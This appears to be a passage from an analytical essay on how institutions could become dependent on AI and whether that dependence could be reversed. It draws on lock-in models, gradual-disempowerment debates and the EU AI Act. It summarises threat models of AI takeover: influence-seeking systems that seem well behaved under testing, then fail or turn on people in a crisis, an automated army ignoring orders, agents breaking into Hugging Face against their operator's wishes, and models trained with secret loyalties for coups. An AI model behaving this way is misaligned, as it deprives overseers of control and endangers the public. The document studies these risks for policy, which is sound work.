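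Nozick notes that his examples need not be correct explanations. A good invisible-hand story shows that something could have happened without a plan, but showing that it did takes separate evidence. An unplanned result also isn't necessarily fair. As the Fraser Institute's *The Minimal State* (2023) explains, Nozick's dominant agency stops outsiders from enforcing their own rights against its clients because that would be too risky, and he thinks it must compensate the outsiders for the disadvantage. On the same principle, a welfare office that closed its counter and took claims only through an AI system would owe something, perhaps a free adviser, to claimants who couldn't use it.

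### Arthur's model of early luck

A product can also drive out its rivals because it becomes more useful as more people use it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how chance can decide which product wins in such a case. He published the best-known version in 1989.

Suppose benefit offices choose between two AI systems, A and B, one office at a time and in random order. Half of them prefer A by 4 points on some scale of usefulness, and the other half prefer B by 4 points. Each office that has already chosen a system makes it worth 0.5 points more to the next one, because the supplier has fixed more faults and more caseworkers know how to use it. An office that prefers B will choose A anyway if:

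0.5 × (A's adopters − B's adopters) > 4

That is, it switches once A leads by more than 8 adopters.

| A's lead over B | How much better A is for an office that prefers B |
|---|---|
| 0 | −4 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 6 |

At first, A's lead goes up or down by one with each office's choice, as if decided by a coin toss. Once the lead reaches 9, even the offices that prefer B choose A, so it can only grow. The same happens for B if it gets 9 ahead. On average, it takes 81 choices for one system to lock out the other, and each is equally likely to win. But if the first three offices happen to prefer A, A's chance of winning rises to two-thirds. A historian might later credit A's success to its quality, when it was due to the order in which the offices chose.

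The worse system can win even when chance plays no part. In another of Arthur's examples, reproduced in Puffert's *Path Dependence*, every adopter has the same tastes. System A is worth 10 points to the first adopter and gains 1 point for every ten adoptions. System B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 points for every ten. The first adopter sensibly picks A, and so does everyone after. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 points, while B would have been worth 31 if the same 90 had chosen it.

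Railways are a real case of an early choice that lasted. George Stephenson, who built some of the first modern railways in Britain, kept the track width he knew from horse-drawn coal wagons at a few mines near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly favoured wider tracks since, but new lines had to connect to old ones, and more than half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's width.

Arthur assumes that nobody owns or promotes the competing technologies. That suits track widths, but AI models have owners who can set prices and hire salespeople. According to Puffert, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued against Arthur that if B will be better in the long run, its owner can sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. OpenAI's low price for California State University could be an attempt to get ahead this way, or it might just reflect low costs. Puffert replies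 that owners and buyers often can't tell in advance which technology will turn out better, so they may promote the wrong one.

The model also fits AI brands badly because its adopters choose once and never switch. The Pentagon replaced Claude within about seven months, and California State can cancel its contract each year. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of extra users level off. Several AI companies have shared the market so far.

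It may fit the choice between AI and human expertise better. Each office that relies on AI gives suppliers more experience with its kind of work. When an office stops training caseworkers in the regulations, it leaves fewer courses, teachers and experienced people for other offices. Past some point, even an office that prefers human experts might not find enough of them. The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe is weakest here. OpenAI can sell its product at a loss to win early customers, but no company can expect to profit later from preserving human knowledge of the housing rules, because nobody owns it. The state could pay to preserve that knowledge, but someone would have to make that decision.

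Training may matter more than the product itself, as it did with the QWERTY keyboard. According to the economic historian Paul David, typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on QWERTY machines first. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the keyboard that offices had. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that the rival Dvorak keyboard would have been at most 2% to 6% more efficient, so the world lost very little. Universities that give every student ChatGPT could have an effect similar to that of the typing schools, but the loss would be much larger than a few percent if graduates never learned to check its answers.

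### Christiano's two scenarios

Nozick and Arthur explain how everyone could end up with the same arrangement, but not why that arrangement would be bad for them. Paul Christiano gave an influential early answer about AI in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that AI catastrophe would probably not look like a sudden attack by one malicious system, and described two other ways it could happen.

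In the scenario he called "going out with a whimper", society drifts towards goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that someone can score quickly. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and persuading people is easier than helping them find out what is true. A welfare office might judge its software by how many decisions end in an appeal. Better decisions would lower that number, but so would refusal letters that discourage people from appealing.

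People can fix a bad measure once they notice it, but Christiano worries that the systems will eventually become too complex for human reasoning to correct. People would then use AI to do the correcting, and would judge that AI by something easy to measure too. Many people would get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

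In Paul Christiano's "going out with a bang" scenario, some AI systems seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and scoring well helps these systems gain influence because people give more work to systems that seem helpful. Testing for good behaviour may then only reward systems for seeming well behaved. Such systems would stay useful until a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, when many of them could fail or turn against people at once, leaving humans unable to recover. People could also lose control quietly, for example if generals gave an order one day and the automated army ignored it.

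Only the drift towards measurable goals is an invisible-hand explanation, because no human or machine in it aims at the outcome. In the other scenario, the developers don't intend the result, but the AI systems seek influence. Evidence for one scenario is therefore weak evidence for the other. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together towards a goal their operator didn't want. That makes AI systems with aims of their own more believable, but the incident isn't evidence about whether a welfare office will drift towards bad targets.

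Even the quieter scenario may involve more force than it seems to. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that its wording misleads readers into imagining a future without robot armies. He argued that if AI systems with badly chosen goals ran the economy and the military, people would be unable to take control back by force. His scenario goes well beyond the fifth premise, which requires only that institutions depend on AI.

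### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues list Christiano's essay among their predecessors, but they begin their argument about gradual disempowerment by asking why economies and states serve people at all. People steer institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also steer institutions just by being necessary to them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

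People can buy what they want mainly because employers need their work. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour. States need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, so rulers have a reason to educate and listen to them. A soldier can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a caseworker can look for a way around a harsh rule. Culture depends on people too, since beliefs that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities.

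If AI did nearly all of this work, companies and states would no longer need people to do it. Companies could make money without paying wages, and states could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. People might still vote, but governments would have less reason to care about the result. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which get much of their income from sources such as oil. Because these states depend less on taxing their citizens, their rulers can ignore most of them as long as they keep the elite and the army loyal.

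The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that states must stop serving people they don't need. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, though it was a democracy beforehand. Most rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these states still need millions of other people, so nobody has seen what happens when a state needs hardly anyone. This is a fair reply, but it means their most important claim has no direct precedent.

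Changes in one part of society could then make the others worse. Suppose AI pushes down wages and voters ask the state to share out the profits. Citizens used to support the state through their taxes, but now the state supports them and can threaten to stop. Companies use their growing profits to lobby politicians and advertise the benefits of automation. If the state responds by controlling what companies may publish, it gains power over what citizens know. Each remedy is reasonable by itself, but it relies more on an institution that AI is also weakening.

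Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of this needs a deliberate scheme or a power grab by AI. Companies adopt AI to cut costs or, in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, to gain from central control, and states adopt it to keep up with other states. A company or country that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. Filters in Nozick's sense therefore explain much more here than they could in a welfare office.

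In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, people have plenty of money and entertainment but a shrinking say in what the economy produces. In the extreme version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't meet their basic needs. The fifth premise requires much less than either. It could be true even if gradual disempowerment never happened, because a city's offices could come to depend on AI while most of its residents still had jobs.

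### Warnings, ownership and taxes

The most detailed criticism comes from the researcher Tom Davidson in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. Davidson accepts that AI could make most people less powerful, but doubts that it could disempower everyone unless AI systems were misaligned. He argues that aligned, truthful systems would warn the leaders of the main countries and AI companies if those leaders were about to lose control. Only a few dozen people would then have to agree to change course, and AI could help them reach a deal.

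Kulveit replied in the comments that it matters whom the AI is aligned with. If a government's AI serves the institution, officials may end up rubber-stamping whatever the institution seems to require. If it serves the president personally, a republic could turn into a dictatorship, and other people would fight that. Davidson asked why officials in the first case would not see the danger and change the AI's goals. Kulveit thinks leaders often serve large institutions more than they control them.

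Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for the opposing view. Companies might stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer to hear that they are right. Leaders who wanted to feel good about competing would buy flattering AI too, and nobody would get the warning. Davidson found this argument more convincing than expected but still didn't think the risk was large, because AI has to be truthful where customers can check it, and AI companies' own staff would want honest advice. Anthropic's study of its chatbot gives the worry some support, since users gave above-average ratings to conversations that might have distorted their beliefs.

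As for the fifth premise, people can believe a warning and still carry on. A truthful chatbot could tell the caseworker that relying on it is making her forget the regulations. She would still have forty files to finish, and she would gain little by being the only person in the office to read the rules. A warning helps more when it reaches someone who can change everyone's situation, such as a minister who can reduce the number of files.

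Davidson's other main objection is that people could still have money even if nobody earned wages, and with that money they would decide what AI produced, including films and news. People would still own companies and land, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give it to people.

Kulveit answered that property and taxes depend on the state to enforce them, so this solution makes people rely on the state even more. Davidson said that property already depends completely on the state. Another participant replied that a worker who loses her savings today can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. That reply shows that people without wages would have more to lose, but not that the state would take it from them.

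Kulveit argued that people's tastes come largely from the culture around them, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes what they want to buy. People with very little money can already influence billionaires through social media. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI that produced the films and the news. The experiment with a covertly slanted chatbot also suggests that changing people's settled opinions is harder than Kulveit's argument implies, though it covered only one topic and lasted only eight weeks.

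The two sides also disagreed about the history of the British monarchy. Kulveit pointed out that Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Formal power can therefore long outlast real power. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and James II lost his throne. On this reading, the monarchy is a better precedent for a violent takeover followed by a negotiated surrender than for gradual drift.

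Davidson concludes that, without misalignment, the likely result is extreme inequality of power, with a small group of business owners and officials staying in charge while everyone else loses influence. Davidson guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

This is a serious objection to Kulveit and colleagues, but a much weaker one to the fifth premise. Davidson accepts that the small group might never seize power. Its members could let competition run its course and end up in charge. Nobody would have planned their dominance, and they would be the holders of power that the fourth premise requires.

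### Deliberate seizure

Some people might seize power deliberately rather than gain it through competition. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. According to Forethought's short summary of the research, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and even established democracies are at risk.

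A leader could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model, so that it seemed to serve an army while really serving one person. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for planning and cyberattacks to themselves until they were strong enough to act.

A "hidden-hand explanation", in Nozick's term, traces seemingly unconnected facts to somebody's design, as conspiracy theories do. Some conspiracies are real, so this isn't a reason to dismiss the danger of a coup. Evidence of a hidden hand would include a secret loyalty in a model, an order to hide a capability or messages between the plotters. The fifth premise would instead be supported by finding offices that had let their older ways of working decay for ordinary reasons, such as cost and time.

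Evidence that someone is plotting to gain power through AI does little to establish that people are drifting into dependence on it, and vice versa. If investigators found a secret loyalty in a military model, they would know that somebody had a plan, but not whether caseworkers were forgetting the housing rules. A tribunal that couldn't work without AI would be evidence of dependence, but not of a plot to exploit it. Sometimes the two explanations even compete. If documents proved that one company had deliberately made itself indispensable to a country's courts, there would be less reason to think the courts had become dependent without anyone intending it.

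Both dangers depend on AI being able to replace people whose cooperation rulers now need. An army that could fight without soldiers would make a coup easier and remove one of the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give for states to serve their citizens. Evidence of such an army should therefore make both dangers seem more likely, but it wouldn't show that either was under way.

The remedies overlap even less. Davidson and colleagues recommend checking models for secret loyalties, but that would not help an office that depends on a loyal model. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. That would make it harder for one company's leader to control an army through the company's software, but the army would still depend on AI, as the Pentagon did after it replaced Claude.

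Researchers could test how much AI companies' ambitions contribute to dominance that nobody intended. They could compare offices that the companies courted with discounts and sales teams with similar offices that the companies ignored. If the ignored offices lost their older ways of working just as fast, the sales campaigns did not cause the dependence.

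## Whether the dependence could be undone

The sixth premise is that once institutions depend on AI, the dependence is hard to undo. Stopping may be legally easy, since a minister could tell the welfare office to stop using AI and the office could cancel its contract, but the office would still have to decide new claims. For that, it would need enough caseworkers who know the regulations. It would also need records that a person can read, which is a problem if the reasons for old decisions survive only as AI summaries in a supplier's format. Finally, it would need a substitute for any work that nobody can do by hand, such as comparing one claim with a million others.

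The dependence is reversible in practice if the office has these things, or could get them before the disruption did more harm than the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply a similar test to humanity as a whole. They argue that delegating decisions to AI does not in itself permanently take power from people, because they may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A caseworker who may overrule the software but no longer knows the rules hardly has an effective decision right.

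### The cost of switching off

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a week and handles all of them with AI. Without AI, its staff could handle 3,000. A court finds a serious fault and orders the agency to switch the AI off. In the first week, about 7,000 claims go unanswered. The agency hires and trains people, and its capacity rises evenly until it reaches 10,000 again after 26 weeks. The average shortfall is half of 7,000, so the backlog by then is:

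(10,000 − 3,000) × 26 / 2 = 91,000 claims

In week 26 the agency can only keep up with new claims, so the backlog remains. Someone who applied that week would wait about nine weeks for the agency to reach her file. If the agency found enough staff to process another 1,000 claims a week, it would need 91 more weeks to clear the backlog.

| Weekly claims handled without AI at the start | Weeks to full capacity | Backlog by then |
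|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 26 | 91,000 |
| 3,000 | 52 | 182,000 |
| 6,000 | 26 | 52,000 |
| 6,000 | 13 | 26,000 |

Twenty-six weeks is probably optimistic. The people best able to train new caseworkers are the ones deciding the 3,000 claims, so training would slow them down at first. The agency also can't switch off the claimants' chatbots. If the chatbots raised claims to 12,000 a week, the backlog after 26 weeks would be 143,000 and still growing by 2,000 a week.

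Given these numbers, a sensible minister could keep a faulty system. Suppose the fault makes the AI wrongly refuse 2% of claims, which is 200 people a week, or 5,200 over 26 weeks. A wrong refusal is worse than a late payment, but switching the AI off would leave more than 17 times as many claims waiting, some of them from people who can't pay their rent.

However, the backlog of 91,000 would result from a sudden stop. An agency that planned its exit could keep the AI running while it trained people, and no backlog would build up. It would have to pay for both the AI and the trainees for half a year or more, and put up with the fault in the meantime. An agency in this position can still stop using the AI, but only slowly and at some expense, so it is poorly prepared for an emergency.

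### Jedlička's critique

The example starts after the agency has lost most of its staff. Jedlička doubts that societies would let things get that far without resisting. He examines two accounts of slow AI catastrophe, the one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which moderate harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Both describe only the feedback between parts of society that makes the danger worse. For example, losing jobs weakens workers, who then can't resist further automation. Jedlička points out that losing jobs can also make workers angry enough to stop it.

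He thinks such accounts leave out several things, including that people act on their interpretation of events. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, if claimants came to see AI refusals as illegitimate, an office might have to give up even accurate software. Jedlička's "social singularity" is an extreme case, in which the expectation of very powerful AI changes society so much that it redirects or stops AI development.

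Another omission is organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects conflict between people who live off AI and people who lose out because of it.

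The EU has stricter AI laws than the US and a longer tradition of protecting workers, while China's ruling party can control both the technology and what people say about it. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results across states, and thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

This is a good argument against treating the drift as inevitable. Detroit's new rules on facial recognition and the return of handwritten exams at California State are small examples of the feedback he has in mind. But people mostly resist losses they can see. A weaver knew which machine had taken her work, whereas the caseworker who no longer opens the regulations doesn't miss them, and the woman with the chatbot has gained something. Resistance seems much more likely if offices dismiss caseworkers than if the caseworkers stay and forget the rules.

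Some of Jedlička's own points also favour the sixth premise. He lists path dependence, in which early choices limit later ones, among the mechanisms the gradual accounts neglect. Decisions about what text to train on or what a model should refuse may still affect its successors. Workers, suppliers and investors who depend on AI could become a powerful group that defends it. If a state suppresses a revolt against AI, the existing order may become stronger, possibly permanently. He accepts that societies have often corrected course, but warns that this doesn't guarantee they will do so again.

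Arthur's model of early luck implies the same about timing. A union that objects in the first year is defending caseworkers who still know their job. By the fifteenth year, the office would have to train such caseworkers first, and a strike by people the AI can replace would exert little pressure. Jedlička's critique therefore gives more reason to doubt that dependence will become universal than to think a dependent office could easily escape it.

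### Leaving through the market

An office that is unhappy with its AI could also buy from another provider or run its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. The state could also run a model for its own courts, schools and offices.

| Exit | What it replaces | One company's control | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another provider | The company | Passes to another company | Often remain |
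| Open-weight model | The company's hold on access and updates | Mostly ends | Often remain |
| Publicly run model | The company, with a public body | Passes to the state | Remain unless the model is made differently |
| Caseworkers | The AI | Ends | Human mistakes, which can also be shared |

Switching providers is the easiest way out, and the threat of it helps keep prices down and service good. But switching does little to reduce sameness, because models from different companies often make the same errors.

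An open-weight model gives the office more control, because the office can test one version and keep it for years. It can also retrain its copy to treat a relative's loan correctly, if somebody has noticed the mistake. But the office needs engineers and computers to run the model, or must depend on a hosting company. Improvements still come from the developer, who may stop publishing them. The copy also reflects the developer's choices. Jedlička cites tests in which some Chinese models refused politically sensitive questions, in line with Chinese rules. Offices that download the same free model will also share its mistakes.

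A publicly run model would free the welfare office from a foreign company's prices and terms. It might do less for the woman, because the state that refused her claim would also make the model her tribunal uses. By Pettit's standard, she would need an independent body that could inspect the model and force changes. If the office and the tribunal both used a single national model, they would also make mistakes about the same people.

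Companies compete to make fewer mistakes, but they have little reason to pay for a model that makes different mistakes from their rivals' models. A government could pay for one, for instance by commissioning a separate model for tribunals and testing it on cases that the welfare office's model got wrong. It might have to accept a less accurate model.

None of these exits brings back the caseworkers, so the agency in the example could still handle only 3,000 claims a week without AI.

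### What the EU's AI Act requires

A law could require institutions to keep people in charge. The EU's AI Act attempts this for uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. *Annex III*, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists these uses. In education, the list includes systems that decide on admissions, evaluate learning or watch for cheating in tests. In welfare, it includes systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes systems that police use to assess the reliability of evidence or the risk of reoffending, and systems that help judges or arbitrators research and interpret facts and law.

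On paper, the Act covers most of the woman's case. It covers her son's tutor if the tutor evaluates his work to steer what he learns next, the software that recommends refusing her claim, and the program that drafts the tribunal's ruling. These entries don't cover the ordinary chatbot she asks for advice.

The Act has a large gap in its coverage of armies and intelligence agencies. Verfassungsblog quotes the clause that excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European version of Maven would fall outside the Act. According to DATUREX, such a system comes under the Act if somebody uses it for ordinary policing.

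Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses on this list. It cites late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities.

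If a system is already on the market or in use before the new date in December 2027, the duties generally apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A welfare office that installs AI now could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before these duties apply, which is long enough for habits to form. From December 2027 until the 2030 deadline, the office will also have a reason to keep its old system, because a replacement that first came onto the market after the rules took effect would have to comply at once.

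The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and stop it safely with a button or similar control.

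The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

Neither article requires the office to be able to do the work without the system. An overseer can set the software aside for one claim, but not for 10,000 a week if the staff can handle only 3,000. The duty to suspend could even give an office a strong reason not to look closely for risks, if it knows that a suspension would leave it with 91,000 unanswered claims.

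The July amendments also weakened a rule that might have helped. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The European Union justified this by the burden on small companies, but the change applies to large public agencies too. Neither version covers knowledge of the housing rules, which the office would need to carry on without AI.

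Much will depend on which systems regulators classify as "high-risk". In examples based on draft guidelines, the European Commission includes a system that flags benefit applications for investigation, even though a person then decides whether there is fraud. It also includes a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claim. But the Commission exempts a system that only summarizes medical reports, because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

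That exemption is reasonable if caseworkers do read the reports. But a caseworker with forty files a day may read only the summary, which then has more influence than the exemption allows for. The same office could start out exempt and gradually become dependent without changing its software.

A legislature could close the main gap by requiring each agency to state how many cases a week it could decide without AI and how long it would take to return to full capacity. The agency would have to prove both in a regular exercise. It could reduce its backlog in advance by having caseworkers decide a share of claims from start to finish without AI. This would cost money every year for protection the agency might never need, and ministers looking for savings would be tempted to cut it first.

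### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever deliberately give up control. On November 25, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think people will and should safely hand some authority to superintelligent AI rather than fight to keep it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Anthropic disputed this account of its views and said that it trains Claude to preserve human control.

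Rivals had already taken the opposite position. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all human agency would be "a terrible sales pitch".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compares government by AI with autocracy, whose supporters have long promised faster and better decisions. He argues that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination in exchange. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* cites earlier remarks that sound different. In February 2026, he said that "we really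 want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, and in 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and order people around.

Amodei argues that his critics confuse AI that does a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, with AI that governs by making political decisions. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* also reports that he wants governments, companies, individuals and society at large to share decisions about how much AI may do alone. He accused rivals of talking about human agency while selling the same kind of automation.

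The distinction works for a car but is much less clear in a welfare office. Summarizing a file and drafting a refusal are both tasks. If AI does both for every claim and caseworkers approve nearly everything it produces, it largely determines how the state treats poor people, although nobody has handed over any political decision. Both sides in the dispute were discussing a deliberate transfer of authority, so they could agree to forbid one without affecting this kind of dependence.

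Anthropic may face a similar problem. In its filing for a stock market listing, it reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Its engineers can presumably still read and change that code, but it is unclear whether they could keep up the pace without Claude. The company has little reason to test this while it is competing with other developers.

Politicians and other companies have proposed firmer commitments to human control. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could help an office discover a shared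 mistake, but a general principle of human control would not specify how many caseworkers a benefits agency should keep.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models is more specific. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), in THE Journal, reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if it could succeed only by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to have a revised version guide development from 2027. The shutdown rule matters most if AI systems have aims of their own, because a model that resisted shutdown would make it harder to end the dependence. In the ordinary case, the software would stop when told to, and the obstacle would be that the agency relied on it too heavily to shut it down.

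### The pace of institutions

How soon any of this becomes urgent depends on how fast institutions change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those abilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended work.

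If they are right, there is time to prevent the worst dependence. Suppose an office's capacity to work without AI shrinks by a tenth each year as experienced caseworkers leave. That capacity would take between 11 and 12 years to fall from 10,000 claims a week to 3,000. If it shrank by a fifth each year, the same fall would take more than five years. The office might also keep people longest for open-ended questions, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing three appointments, and those people would preserve some of the knowledge needed to stop depending on AI.

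With slow change, though, the loss would not look alarming in any single year, and the office would notice it only if somebody measured it. The slow hiring, training and purchasing that delay AI's arrival would also delay its removal. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months by buying another product, but an agency that wanted its caseworkers back would have to rebuild an organisation.

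Kapoor and colleagues call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For a welfare office, resilience would mean paying some caseworkers to practise work that the software already does well. On this argument, the sixth premise depends largely on budgets. An office that funded this practice every year could stop using AI when it needed to, however capable the models had become. If the funding ended, the office could become unable to stop, even if the models never improved again.
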